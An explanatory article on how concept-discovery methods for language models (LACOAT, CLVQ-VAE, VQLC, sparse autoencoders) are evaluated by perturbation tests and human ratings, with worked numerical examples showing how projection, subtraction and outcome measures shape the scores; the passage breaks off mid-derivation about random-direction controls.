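# Evaluating discovered concepts in language models: what perturbation tests and human agreement ratings can and cannot show

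## What is a discovered concept, and what would make it a good explanation?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. People can't tell what these numbers mean just by reading them. Researchers use concept-discovery methods to find recurring patterns in the activations, such as a group of words with nearly the same activations, and propose these patterns as explanations of the model's predictions. Each pattern is called a discovered concept, or concept for short. Unlike older methods, which looked in the network for a notion that a researcher had already chosen, such as "noun", concept discovery finds the patterns first and leaves any naming until later.

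Researchers usually support a concept with two kinds of evidence. They remove it from the activations and see whether the prediction changes. They also show people a picture of it and ask what it means or what the model predicted. Knowing what a concept is made of helps in judging what each result supports.

### From a review to a prediction

One example is a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Many published experiments use RoBERTa, which Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) presented as a more carefully trained version of Google's language model BERT. Both models learn general patterns of language from large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of labelled film reviews.

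Software first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The base version of RoBERTa has twelve layers, and each layer gives every token a vector of 768 numbers, called its token representation. A layer computes a token's new vector partly from the vectors of the tokens around it, so "imitation" gets a different vector in an insult than in a compliment. A special token, [CLS], corresponds to no word and gathers information from the whole text. Its last vector is the sentence representation, from which a small final part of the network, the classification head, computes the scores for "positive" and "negative". Text-generating models such as Llama have no [CLS] token, so researchers use the average of all the token vectors, or the last token's vector, instead.

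*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a review that is a useful example because the classifier mislabels it. The model predicts "negative", but the review is positive and describes Lloyd Bridges doing a "decent imitation of Brando's godfather" and Pamela Gidley mocking Sharon Stone.

An attribution method, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input tokens, might point to "imitation" without showing what about the word mattered. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection with the word "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. A concept should narrow the possibilities by showing which other words the model treats in the same way. For the Bridges review, the concept that Garg and colleagues found includes "lifted",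 "fake", "parody" and "ripped". From those words, a reader can form the hypothesis that the model treats imitation as a fault.

### Clusters, codebooks and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to find concepts is to cluster token representations. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) ran news sentences through BERT and sorted the vectors of about 210,000 tokens into 1,000 clusters per layer. Their algorithm starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. Some clusters drew finer distinctions than grammatical categories do. For example, BERT's last layer had one cluster for decimal numbers that were percentages and another for decimals that were sums of money. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper" with "Moms" and "Granny", even where the sentence didn't indicate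 anyone's sex.

Dalvi and colleagues called a cluster a concept only if people could find a linguistic meaning in it. Three annotators looked at 279 clusters and accepted 243, or 87%. The researchers left open whether the other 36 were meaningful, since BERT may well learn relations that people cannot recognise. Later papers dropped this requirement and call every cluster a concept, so human readability is now something to measure rather than part of the definition.

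A second approach learns a codebook. Garg and colleagues' method, CLVQ-VAE, trains an extra network between layers 8 and 12 of RoBERTa. An encoder slightly adjusts each token representation from layer 8, and the network replaces the result with the nearest of 400 codebook vectors. (During training, it picks randomly among the five nearest, favoring closer ones, so that more of the codebook is used.) A decoder then reconstructs the layer-12 activations from the replacements. In the trained codebook, "entertainment" is assigned to vector 137 in one negative review and to vector 73 in a positive one. Of the tokens assigned to vector 137, 91% come from negative reviews, and 97% of those assigned to vector 73 come from positive reviews. The decoder also receives the encoder's output from before the replacement, so an accurate reconstruction does not prove that the codebook carried the information.

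*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents VQLC, a method that learns a codebook on the last layer alone. It was designed mainly to use fewer computing resources than hierarchical clustering, which compares every token with every other. In the paper's trial, hierarchical clustering took 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens and failed beyond that, while VQLC handled 500,000 tokens with about 2.5 gigabytes.

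Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can assign more than one concept to a token. An SAE takes an activation vector *h*, computes a much longer list of strengths *z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), where σ is a simple non-linear function, and rebuilds the activation as *ĥ* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. Each position in *z* is a feature, the SAE's version of a concept, and the matching column of *W*ₔ is its direction in activation space. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies an SAE to a BERT classifier of news articles. The SAE has 6,144 features for vectors of 768 numbers, and eight features are active for any one token. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) trains its SAE only on the sentence representation.

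Tight clusters and accurate reconstruction are sensible goals for a search, but a pattern can help with both without affecting the model's prediction. Le Bail and colleagues point out that later layers can discard directions that the classification does not need. Their method, ClassifSAE, therefore trains a small classifier alongside the SAE to reproduce the model's decisions from a subset of the features. This steers the search towards patterns that carry information about the decision, but tests are still needed to show whether the original model uses that information.

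### How LACOAT explains one review

LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), a pipeline by Yu and colleagues, takes a sentence as input and produces a written explanation. The codebook papers reuse much of it.

LACOAT does the preparation once for each model and dataset. It collects the token representations of the training reviews and clusters them layer by layer, with 400 clusters per layer for film reviews. To limit the number of representations, it drops words that occur fewer than five times and samples 20 occurrences of each remaining word, but it keeps every [CLS] vector.

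For each new review, LACOAT first finds the salient tokens, those that contributed most to the prediction. It uses Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that moves the input in small steps from an all-zero baseline to its real value and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each token along the way. LACOAT keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together account for half of the total attribution. A second, much simpler classifier, trained to predict a vector's cluster, then assigns each of these tokens to a cluster. Finally, ChatGPT receives the review and a sample from the cluster and writes a sentence or two on what they have in common.

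Each step can go wrong. For the last layer of RoBERTa on film reviews, the cluster classifier picked the right cluster for 70.8% of held-out representations and had it among its top five choices for 95.7%, so a reader will fairly often see a neighbour of the correct cluster. When Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the predicted label for the written summary, it connected the review, cluster and label whether or not the label was correct, so they withhold the label.

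The explanation a reader sees also depends on the layer. For one negative review, the cluster at RoBERTa's input layer contained both positive and negative comparative and superlative adjectives. At layer 6, it contained mostly negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the salient token is [CLS], which doesn't correspond to a word, so LACOAT shows five random sentences from the cluster instead. Yu and colleagues consider these last-layer explanations the most informative.

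The discovered concepts match the prediction so well partly because the classification head computes its answer from the same [CLS] vector that determines the cluster. Of RoBERTa's 400 last-layer clusters, 380 drew at least 90% of their tokens from reviews of a single class, compared with 45 at the input layer. In more than 99% of cases, the salient representation in the last layer lay in a cluster of the class that the model predicted. Five sentences from that cluster will therefore tend to reveal the prediction, whatever else they share. Yu and colleagues also changed "laughing" to "kidding" in a review that BERT had misclassified, and both the prediction and the cluster changed. The two would probably change together whichever property of the sentence the prediction depended on.

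### Vector, tokens and picture

In the VQLC paper, Yu and colleagues define a concept as a concept vector together with the tokens assigned to it. Readers and annotators see a concept visualisation, such as a word cloud, or a label in words. The vector, the tokens, and the visualisation or label are all called a "concept".

| Method | Concept vector | Tokens | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
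| LACOAT | Average of the representations in the cluster | Members of the cluster | Words, or five sentences in the last layer, with a summary by ChatGPT |
| CLVQ-VAE | Codebook vector | Tokens nearest to that vector | Word cloud |
| VQLC | Average of the encoded representations that share a code | Tokens with that code | Word cloud of the 100 most frequent tokens |
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction belonging to the feature, or an average over its tokens | Tokens on which the feature is active | Text snippets with high activation, or a label by a language model |

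The choice of vector is less settled than the table suggests. VQLC's training produces a codebook vector for each code, but Yu and colleagues replace it with an average from a final pass over the data, because the codebook vector is still influenced by earlier training. SAEs allow more choices. Le Bail and colleagues set a feature's strength to zero, which removes the contribution of its column of *W*ₔ. Garg and colleagues use the feature's row of *W*ₑ, the weights that detect it. When comparing SAEs with VQLC, Yu and colleagues average the activations of all tokens on which the feature is the strongest. These three vectors can point in different directions, so a result for one may not hold for the others.

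Showing a concept as a word cloud or a set of snippets loses information. A word cloud omits the sentences the words came from, so "entertainment" looks the same whether it came from vector 137 or vector 73, and viewers can tell which only from the other words in the cloud. VQLC's clouds also leave out punctuation and common function words. Snippets keep some context, but perhaps too little. Kerrigan and colleagues watched five doctoral students use their tool and noted that a snippet copied out of its article may no longer activate the feature in the same way, because words outside the snippet had contributed to the activation.

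Describing a feature in words adds another layer of interpretation. Typically, a language model reads the passages that activate the feature most and proposes a description. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey this practice in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and find that the descriptions vary with the prompt and the model that writes them. In one early project, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons (single units) in the language model GPT-2 XL, and a second model then tried to predict each neuron's activity from its label. Only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or higher, where 1 is the maximum.

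A perturbation test uses the concept's vector to remove the concept from the sentence representation, then measures the change in output. Researchers could replace the word cloud without changing the score. Human raters judge the word cloud, so their ratings would stay the same if the vector changed but the cloud did not.

### Coherent, informative, used

Three claims about the Bridges review are easy to confuse. The first is that people find the concept coherent and agree that "lifted", "fake", "parody" and "ripped" have to do with copying. The second is that people can infer the model's prediction from the concept, guessing "negative" from those words alone. The third is that the model uses the concept, meaning that it predicted "negative" at least partly because of this pattern in its activations.

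The first two could hold while the third fails. Suppose reviews that call a film an imitation also tend to complain about the pacing, and the model responds only to those complaints. The cluster of copying words would still form and lean negative. Annotators would correctly interpret the cluster and guess the prediction, but they would be wrong about the cause. Conversely, some of the 36 clusters that made no sense to Dalvi and colleagues' annotators may reflect relations that BERT depends on.

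Le Bail and colleagues found some sign of this separation when they measured three properties individually: whether a set of concepts is complete (the prediction stays the same when the concepts replace the original activation), whether removing a concept changes the output, and whether a concept is interpretable. ClassifSAE produced sparser and cleaner concepts than the other methods tested but came second to HI-Concept on causal effect. They describe this result as a trade-off. They scored interpretability automatically, using a separate text-comparison model to measure how similar the sentences that activate a concept are to each other. The trade-off therefore concerns this kind of coherence and may not hold for human ratings.

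Garg and colleagues infer the third claim from the second. In their study, annotators who saw only word clouds matched the model's prediction 78% of the time, in a sample that included reviews the model had got wrong. The researchers conclude that the concepts reflect "the model's internal logic". The result does show that the clouds carry information about the model's predictions, including its mistakes, but a cluster can carry that information simply because its tokens come mostly from reviews of one class.

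### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for this distinction come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's prediction. Coherence is a matter of plausibility, while the claim that the model uses a concept is about faithfulness. Helping people guess the prediction doesn't fit neatly under either term, which may be why authors often count it as faithfulness.

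Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They argue that to judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, a person would have to know that reasoning already, and then nobody would need the explanation. People can only compare the explanation with their own idea of a good reason, which can mislead them. For example, "it contains an imitation" is a poor reason for calling the favourable Bridges review negative, and an annotator might well mark it down, yet it could be an accurate account of the model's error. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that rely on the correct labels, because those labels encode what the model ought to do.

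Measuring whether explanations help people perform better avoids relying on their opinions, but it doesn't show that the explanations describe how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

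Jacovi and Goldberg's survey of existing practice includes a test with human participants, forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation and try to name the model's decision. Using this test to measure faithfulness depends on an assumption, which they state explicitly, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Without that assumption, an unfaithful explanation can easily pass. For example, if the "explanation" for the Bridges review were just the word "negative", every participant could name the model's decision without learning anything about the reasons for it.

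The harm a false explanation can do depends on how people use it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

They propose judging faithfulness by degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which the two diverge, and they consider a strict verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" unproductive. A method might be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for answering questions, or for some reviews but not others. Measuring this requires evidence from the model's behaviour. For explanations that highlight words, researchers erase the highlighted words and check whether the decision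 changes. A perturbation test applies the same idea inside the network, to a concept vector instead of words.

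## How does a perturbation test work?

If a classifier classified the Bridges review as negative partly because of a pattern for imitation, deleting that pattern should make "negative" less likely. To test this, researchers choose a token, find its concept vector, remove that vector from the sentence representation and classify again. They then compare the effect with that of removing something else. Published tests share this outline but differ in details, some of which greatly affect the scores.

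### From a salient token to a second prediction

Garg and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to find the salient token, which is the input token that contributed most to the prediction. For BERT and RoBERTa, they trace the raw score (logit) of the predicted class back to the input words. For Llama and Qwen, which generate text, they prompt the model to answer with a single token, such as "0" or "1", and trace the score of that answer token. They use the same salient token for every concept-discovery method they compare.

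Suppose the token is "imitation". The researchers take its representation at layer 8 and find the nearest codebook vector, or the nearest cluster average if they are testing clusters. They then remove this vector from the layer 8 sentence representation, which stands for the whole review, without changing the token's own representation. The test measures whether a direction found in the representations of individual tokens also matters in the sentence representation.

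The LACOAT and VQLC tests alter a vector in the last layer, where RoBERTa's salient token is [CLS]. The altered vector goes straight to the model's final step, which produces a new prediction. Layer 8 does not feed directly into that step, so Garg and colleagues classify the altered vector with a probe, a small classifier they trained separately.

Any edit to an activation might disturb the prediction, so the researchers need a control. In the LACOAT test, Yu and colleagues subtract five random vectors of the same length as the concept vector and average the results. Garg and colleagues project out a random direction. In another control, they project out codebook vectors that the salient token was not assigned to.

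### Subtraction and projection

Let *x* be the sentence representation and *c* the concept vector. The LACOAT test subtracts one from the other:

*x*′ = *x* − *c*

Since *c* is the cluster's average, the formula removes the same amount from every sentence assigned to that cluster, however much of the concept the sentence contains. If *x* contains only a little of it, subtraction overshoots and leaves a negative amount. Orthogonal projection avoids this by measuring the amount first:

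*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*c* / ‖*c*‖²) *c*

The dot product *x*·*c* multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results, and ‖*c*‖² is the dot product of *c* with itself. The fraction gives the number of copies of *c* that *x* contains, and the formula removes that many, which makes *x*′·*c* zero. The length of *c* doesn't affect the result, because if *c* were twice as long, *x* would contain half as many copies of it. Garg and colleagues chose projection because it targets the concept more precisely, and they used it even when testing LACOAT's clusters. The VQLC test also uses projection.

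An invented example with two numbers instead of 768 shows how much the choice can matter. Let *x* = (3, 1) and *c* = (1, 1). Then *x*·*c* = 3 + 1 = 4 and ‖*c*‖² = 2, so *x* contains 4/2 = 2 copies of *c*. Projection removes them, (2, 2), and leaves (1, −1). Suppose the classification head computes its score for "negative" over "positive" by adding the first number to twice the second. The original score is 5, which the logistic function 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁵) turns into a 99.3% probability of "negative".

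| Edit | Resulting vector | Score | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 5 | 99.3% |
| Subtract (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 88.1% |
| Subtract (3, 3) | (0, −2) | −4 | 1.8% |
| Project out (1, 1) or (3, 3) | (1, −1) | −1 | 26.9% |
| Project out the control direction (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 6 | 99.8% |

Projection flips the label to "positive". Whether subtraction flips it depends on the length of the concept vector, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) give different results even though they point in the same direction.

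### Ablation as the smallest change

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts these operations into a general scheme. It defines a concept by an activation function *a*(*h*), which takes an activation vector *h* and returns a number that is positive when the concept is present. For a concept with vector *v*, the simplest function is the dot product *a*(*h*) = *v*·*h*. For an SAE feature, it is *a*(*h*) = ReLU(*v*·*h* + *b*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and *b* sets the threshold at which the feature becomes active.

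Ablating a concept then means finding the vector *h*′ that is closest to *h* and has no activation:

minimise ‖*h*′ − *h*‖² subject to *a*(*h*′) = 0

When the activation function is the dot product *v*·*h*, the smallest edit that reduces the activation to zero moves *h* along *v*. The edited vector is therefore *h*′ = *h* − *kv* for some number *k*, and setting *v*·*h*′ to zero gives *k* = (*v*·*h*) / (*v*·*v*), which is the projection formula. Subtracting *v* itself reduces the activation to zero only if *k* = 1.

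The answer is different for an SAE feature. If the feature is inactive, the smallest change is no change. If it is active, the edit stops at the threshold:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*v*·*h* + *b*) / *v*·*v*) *v*

In the example above, let *v* = (1, 1) and *b* = −1. The feature's activation is then 4 − 1 = 3, and subtracting 1.5*v* reduces it to 0. This leaves (1.5, −0.5), which gives a score of 0.5 and a 62.2% probability of "negative". The predicted label is still "negative", whereas full projection flipped it.

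Li and colleagues also describe a much gentler perturbation, which adds a tiny amount of the concept:

*h*′ = *h* + *ε* *v* / ‖*v*‖

Researchers let *ε* approach zero and measure how fast the output changes. In the example, the score rises by about 2.1 for each unit of length added along (1, 1). A small addition keeps the activation close to one that the model produced. But this rate measures how the model would respond to slightly more of the concept, not how much the concept already contributes to the prediction. A model can be sensitive to a concept that the sentence doesn't contain.

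SAEs raise a further problem because several features are active at once. Garg and colleagues take the ten most active features and remove all of their directions together. These directions overlap, so subtracting ten separate projections would remove the shared parts more than once. The researchers first convert them into perpendicular vectors of length one, *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, that span the same space (the Gram–Schmidt procedure), and then compute:

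*x*′ = *x* − Σⱼ (*x*·*u*ⱼ) *u*ⱼ

Removing more directions usually lowers accuracy more, but not always. BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 68.8% after one feature was removed and 46.6% after ten were. On news articles, the same change raised accuracy from 30.7% to 33.4%.

A perturbation test can also use the SAE's reconstruction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, calculate what the chosen features contribute to the reconstructed activation and subtract only that from the original activation. In the VQLC paper, Yu and colleagues set the chosen features to zero and decode the whole activation again, so any error in the SAE's reconstruction can also affect the output.

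Yu and colleagues also tried a second way of removing SAE concepts, and the two methods gave very different results. On news articles, setting a Qwen model's most active feature to zero changed the model's confidence by 0.030, while removing the average activation of that feature's tokens changed it by 0.338. With Google's Gemma model, setting the feature to zero had the larger effect, 0.197 compared with 0.021.

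### Measuring the change in output

Perturbed accuracy, the accuracy after removal, is easy to understand but hides some of the changes, because corrected mistakes offset new ones. The share of predicted labels that flip counts both. In the LACOAT test on film reviews, accuracy fell by 40.4 percentage points while 43.98% of predicted labels flipped. With only two labels, every flip either creates or corrects a mistake, so about 42.2% of the reviews went from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. Counting flips also doesn't require the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of any measure of faithfulness.

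Neither measure detects a change in probability that doesn't flip the prediction. In the two-number example, subtracting (1, 1) lowered the probability of "negative" from 99.3% to 88.1%, which both would miss. The VQLC test therefore reports the change in confidence, meaning the change in the probability of the prediction. However, a probability near 0 or 1 hardly changes when the score does. Raising the score from 5 to 6 adds less than half a percentage point to the probability, whereas raising it from 0 to 1 adds 23 points.

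For this reason, some researchers prefer the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two answers. They mostly study activation patching, which copies an activation from one input into the model's run on another, but scores and probabilities are related in the same way. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, when GPT-2 XL recalled a fact, the last token of the sentence's subject appeared more important by probability than by logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also uses logit difference as its main measure, rather than the share of predictions flipped. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends trying several measures, treating agreement among them as stronger evidence, and trusting logit difference most when they disagree.

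All of these measures look at one or two answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the complete output distributions before and after removal:

*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *p*′ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the original probability of answer *i*, and *p*′ᵢ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. Projecting out (1, 1) in the example gives a divergence of 1.27, using natural logarithms. This measure suits models that generate text, which output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but it doesn't show which answer became more likely.

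Li and colleagues compared seven combinations of perturbation and outcome measure on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They scored 100 single neurons and 100 SAE features on about 330,000 tokens of text, giving more weight to tokens on which a concept was more active. The outcome measures were the change in the model's training loss, the divergence, and the change in the score of either the predicted token or the correct one. On average, the concept rankings from different combinations had a correlation of only about 0.5. One combination, small additions scored by training loss, was too inconsistent across subsets of the data to meet their standard of reliability. The other six were reliable enough individually, so their moderate agreement suggests that they measure somewhat different things.

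Most papers report the control separately, but it can also be part of the score. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which studies text emotion classifiers, removes the ten leading concepts and subtracts the effect of removing random ones. Removing random concepts lowered the probability of the chosen label by 0.001 to 0.002 on average, so nearly all of the reported difference comes from removing the leading concepts.

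### Results for LACOAT, CLVQ-VAE and VQLC

Yu and colleagues tested LACOAT on three RoBERTa classifiers. The first judges film reviews, and the second judges whether Wikipedia comments are toxic. The third takes sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset and judges whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Original accuracy | After subtracting the concept | After subtracting random vectors | Labels flipped by the concept | Labels flipped by random vectors |
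|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.31% | 55.91% | 96.09% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxic comments | 91.55% | 51.78% | 91.93% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| MNLI | 87.69% | 82.08% | 88.12% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

Subtracting concept vectors had a far larger effect than subtracting random vectors on the first two tasks. The effect on MNLI was much smaller, though still sixteen times that of random vectors. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several concepts, because the task requires reasoning about two sentences. The effect may also be smaller because the MNLI clusters are more mixed. In their counts, 82% of RoBERTa's last-layer clusters on MNLI drew at least 90% of their members from one class, compared with 95% for film reviews and 99% for toxic comments. The average of a more mixed cluster carries less information about the label, so subtracting it should change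 fewer predictions. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

Garg and colleagues tested CLVQ-VAE on four models and three datasets, including AG News, whose articles fall into four categories: world news, sport, business, and science and technology. The table shows the probe's accuracy before and after removing the salient concept, averaged over three training runs of CLVQ-VAE.

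| Dataset | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.8% → 5.9% | 82.5% → 53.1% | 90.5% → 78.5% | 87.3% → 61.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.2% → 61.3% | 90.0% → 73.7% | 84.3% → 79.3% | 83.1% → 58.1% |
| AG News | 72.8% → 9.9% | 74.6% → 64.9% | 89.0% → 87.6% | 88.8% → 75.4% |

The paper reports these changes as drops relative to the original accuracy, ranging from 1.6% (Llama on AG News) to 93.2% (RoBERTa on film reviews). The 93.2% drop is a loss of 81.8 percentage points. It leaves accuracy far below the 50% expected from guessing, which is a reason to look more closely at what the removal does. Projecting out a random direction lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by about six points on film reviews and four on AG News. In the other ten settings, it changed accuracy by about half a point or less.

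Garg and colleagues treat lower accuracy after perturbation as a sign of a more faithful concept. By that measure, CLVQ-VAE did best in five of the twelve settings, clustering in three, a version of the codebook method trained on a single layer in two, and two kinds of SAE in one each. In three of CLVQ-VAE's five wins, the single-layer version came within half a percentage point. CLVQ-VAE beat that version by a wide margin for RoBERTa on toxic comments, where the single-layer codebook lowered accuracy by only one point, but clustering did better than both.

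The VQLC test uses four models from the same families on the same three datasets. The first number in each cell is the average change in confidence after projection, and the second is the share of predictions that changed.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.493; 45.6% | 0.495; 48.0% | 0.060; 36.9% | 0.090; 8.3% |
| Toxic comments | 0.466; 43.6% | 0.479; 49.8% | 0.123; 13.6% | 0.168; 15.8% |
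| AG News | 0.726; 87.5% | 0.749; 87.9% | 0.028; 35.4% | 0.195; 19.6% |

Yu and colleagues compare VQLC with LACOAT and with k-means, a clustering algorithm that needs less computation and assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. VQLC produced the largest change in confidence in seven of the twelve settings, and k-means did in the other five. VQLC changed the most predictions in six settings, k-means in four and LACOAT in two. VQLC's advantage is clearest on Llama and Qwen. The methods are usually very close on BERT and RoBERTa, so which one ranks first can depend on whether the comparison uses confidence or changed predictions.

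A classifier that goes from near certainty to an even split between two labels loses about 0.5 in confidence, and with four labels it loses about 0.75. The observed changes for BERT and RoBERTa are close to these values, which suggests that removal often leaves the classifier with little preference for any label. Small differences would then determine which label it predicts. This would explain why two ways of starting the codebook for RoBERTa's film reviews, in the same paper, gave similar confidence changes but different numbers of changed predictions. Confidence changed by 0.493 in one case and 0.478 in the other, while 45.6% and 29.3% of predictions changed, respectively.

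Llama shows the opposite pattern on AG News, where more than a third of its predictions changed although its confidence moved by only 0.028 on average. This can happen if the top labels were nearly tied before the perturbation. The concepts therefore seem much more important to Llama when measured by changed predictions than by the average change in confidence.

All three papers tested LACOAT's clusters with RoBERTa on film reviews, so their results give an idea of how much the design of the test matters. In the last layer, subtraction flipped 43.98% of labels and projection flipped 35.0%. Projection at layer 8, measured with a probe, lowered accuracy by a relative 28.6%. The papers trained their classifiers separately, so the removal method may not account for the whole difference. Scores from different papers are not on a common scale, so a ranking of methods is meaningful only within one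 test.

### What a positive result establishes

A perturbation test is sound if the edit removes the concept and little else, the model can process the altered vector normally, the control is fair, and the second prediction comes from the model itself. A large effect in a sound test shows that the model's output on the tested inputs would have been different without the part of the sentence representation that lies along the concept vector. This is the kind of causal evidence needed to say that a model uses a concept.

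Finding a concept in a model's activations is much weaker evidence that the model uses it than a perturbation test is. Wang and colleagues compared the SAE features that are active when a language model answers a question directly with those active when it answers after writing out its reasoning. They measured how strongly the two sets overlapped, then removed the shared features and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. Yet overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

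The causal claim applies only to the layer, position and inputs tested. An average can also hide a lot of variation. In LACOAT, 43.98% of the film reviews changed label after losing their most salient concept, so more than half kept theirs. For an individual review, such as the Bridges one, the relevant result is the change in that review's own prediction.

Removing a concept shows whether a prediction needed it. To test whether the concept is enough to produce the prediction, researchers patch it into another input. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that the two tests can disagree. For example, two components might each add 0.5 to the score for "negative", for a total of 1. Deleting either one leaves 0.5, so the label stays the same. Replacing either one with a value of −1 from a positive review makes the total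 −0.5 and flips the label. Patching either component is therefore enough to change the decision, even though the decision doesn't depend on either one alone.

A positive result also does not establish what the concept means. It can show that RoBERTa's prediction for the Bridges review depended on a certain direction, but showing that "imitation" is a good name for that direction requires separate evidence.

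## Does a large drop show that the concept matters?

When Garg and colleagues removed the salient concept from RoBERTa's representations of film reviews, the probe's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. Missing information alone cannot explain why the probe gave the wrong label almost every time.

### Worse than guessing

If the removal had erased everything in the sentence representation that distinguishes positive from negative reviews, the probe's answers would have no connection with the correct labels. A probe that called a share *q* of all reviews "negative" regardless of their content would be right about a share *q* of the negative reviews and 1 − *q* of the positive ones. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy would be 50% for any value of *q*. The probe was instead wrong about 94.1% of reviews, so the vectors it received must still separate the two classes. Reversing all its answers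 would give an accuracy of 94.1%, higher than the original probe's 87.8%.

An invented example shows how projection can reverse a label. Let the sentence representation be *x* = (4, 1) and the concept vector *z* = (4, 2), and suppose the classifier labels a representation "positive" whenever its second number is above zero. Since *x*·*z* = 18 and ‖*z*‖² = 20, the component of *x* along *z* is 0.9*z* = (3.6, 1.8). Projection removes this component and leaves (0.4, −0.8), which the classifier labels "negative".

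The overshoot happens because *z* has more of the second number, relative to the first, than *x* does. Most of the overlap between the two vectors comes from their large first numbers. Subtracting enough of *z* to cancel that overlap takes away more of the second number than *x* had. For vectors (*a*, *b*) and (*p*, *q*) with positive entries, the second number after projection is

*p*(*bp* − *aq*) / (*p*² + *q*²)

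and it is negative whenever *q*/*p* is greater than *b*/*a*. Here 2/4 is greater than 1/4.

| Sentence representation | Direction removed | Result | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (0.4, −0.8) | Positive | Negative |
| (4, −1) | (4, 2) | (1.2, −2.4) | Negative | Negative |
| (4, −1) | (4, −2) | (0.4, 0.8) | Negative | Positive |
| (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | Positive | Undecided |

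Removing (0, 1) erases the label information and leaves the classifier unable to favor either class. Removing (4, 2) from every review would make the classifier label them all negative, giving an accuracy of 50%. In this example, accuracy falls to zero only if positive and negative reviews lose different vectors, each with a component towards the review's own class.

CLVQ-VAE's codebook vectors lean towards one class. For RoBERTa on film reviews, an average of 69% of a vector's tokens came from its more common class, compared with 50% if the assignments had been random. The salient token depends on the label the model predicted, so the choice of which vector to remove can also carry information about that label into the altered representation. This might be why the reversed probe would do better than the original.

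The mechanism in the example may explain the result, but the published accuracies don't establish that it does. Researchers could test it by removing the concept gradually. In the example, the classifier becomes undecided once 56% of the projection is gone, and removing the rest pushes the vector across the decision boundary. If RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 50% partway through the removal and then kept falling, overshooting would be a likely explanation.

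Other results from the same test suggest that the reversal doesn't depend on a precisely defined concept. A codebook trained on layer 8 alone lowered accuracy to 6.3%, and an SAE trained on that layer lowered it to 22.2%. Changing the initialization of CLVQ-VAE's codebook made almost no difference. With only 50 codebook vectors instead of 400, accuracy still fell to 7.7%, although Garg and colleagues say that such a small codebook forces several concepts to share a vector. The cause may be something all these vectors have in common, like the large first number in the example. RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News also fell to 9.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four categories.

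Ranking methods by the lowest accuracy therefore favors those that reverse the model's predictions over those that erase information about the label. A method that removed all information about the label and nothing else would leave film-review accuracy at 50% and rank below CLVQ-VAE, whose altered vectors still separate the classes. On RoBERTa's film reviews, the cross-layer SAE came closest to 50%, at 43.6%, and ranked fourth out of five.

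### How much does a random direction remove?

The usual control for projection is to remove a random direction. This is a weak comparison because removing a random direction from a vector with hundreds of dimensions barely changes the vector.

Take 768 perpendicular directions, turned at random. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of *x*'s components along them add up to ‖*x*‖². None of the directions is special, so each component has the same average squared length. For a random direction *u* of length one in *d* dimensions, this gives

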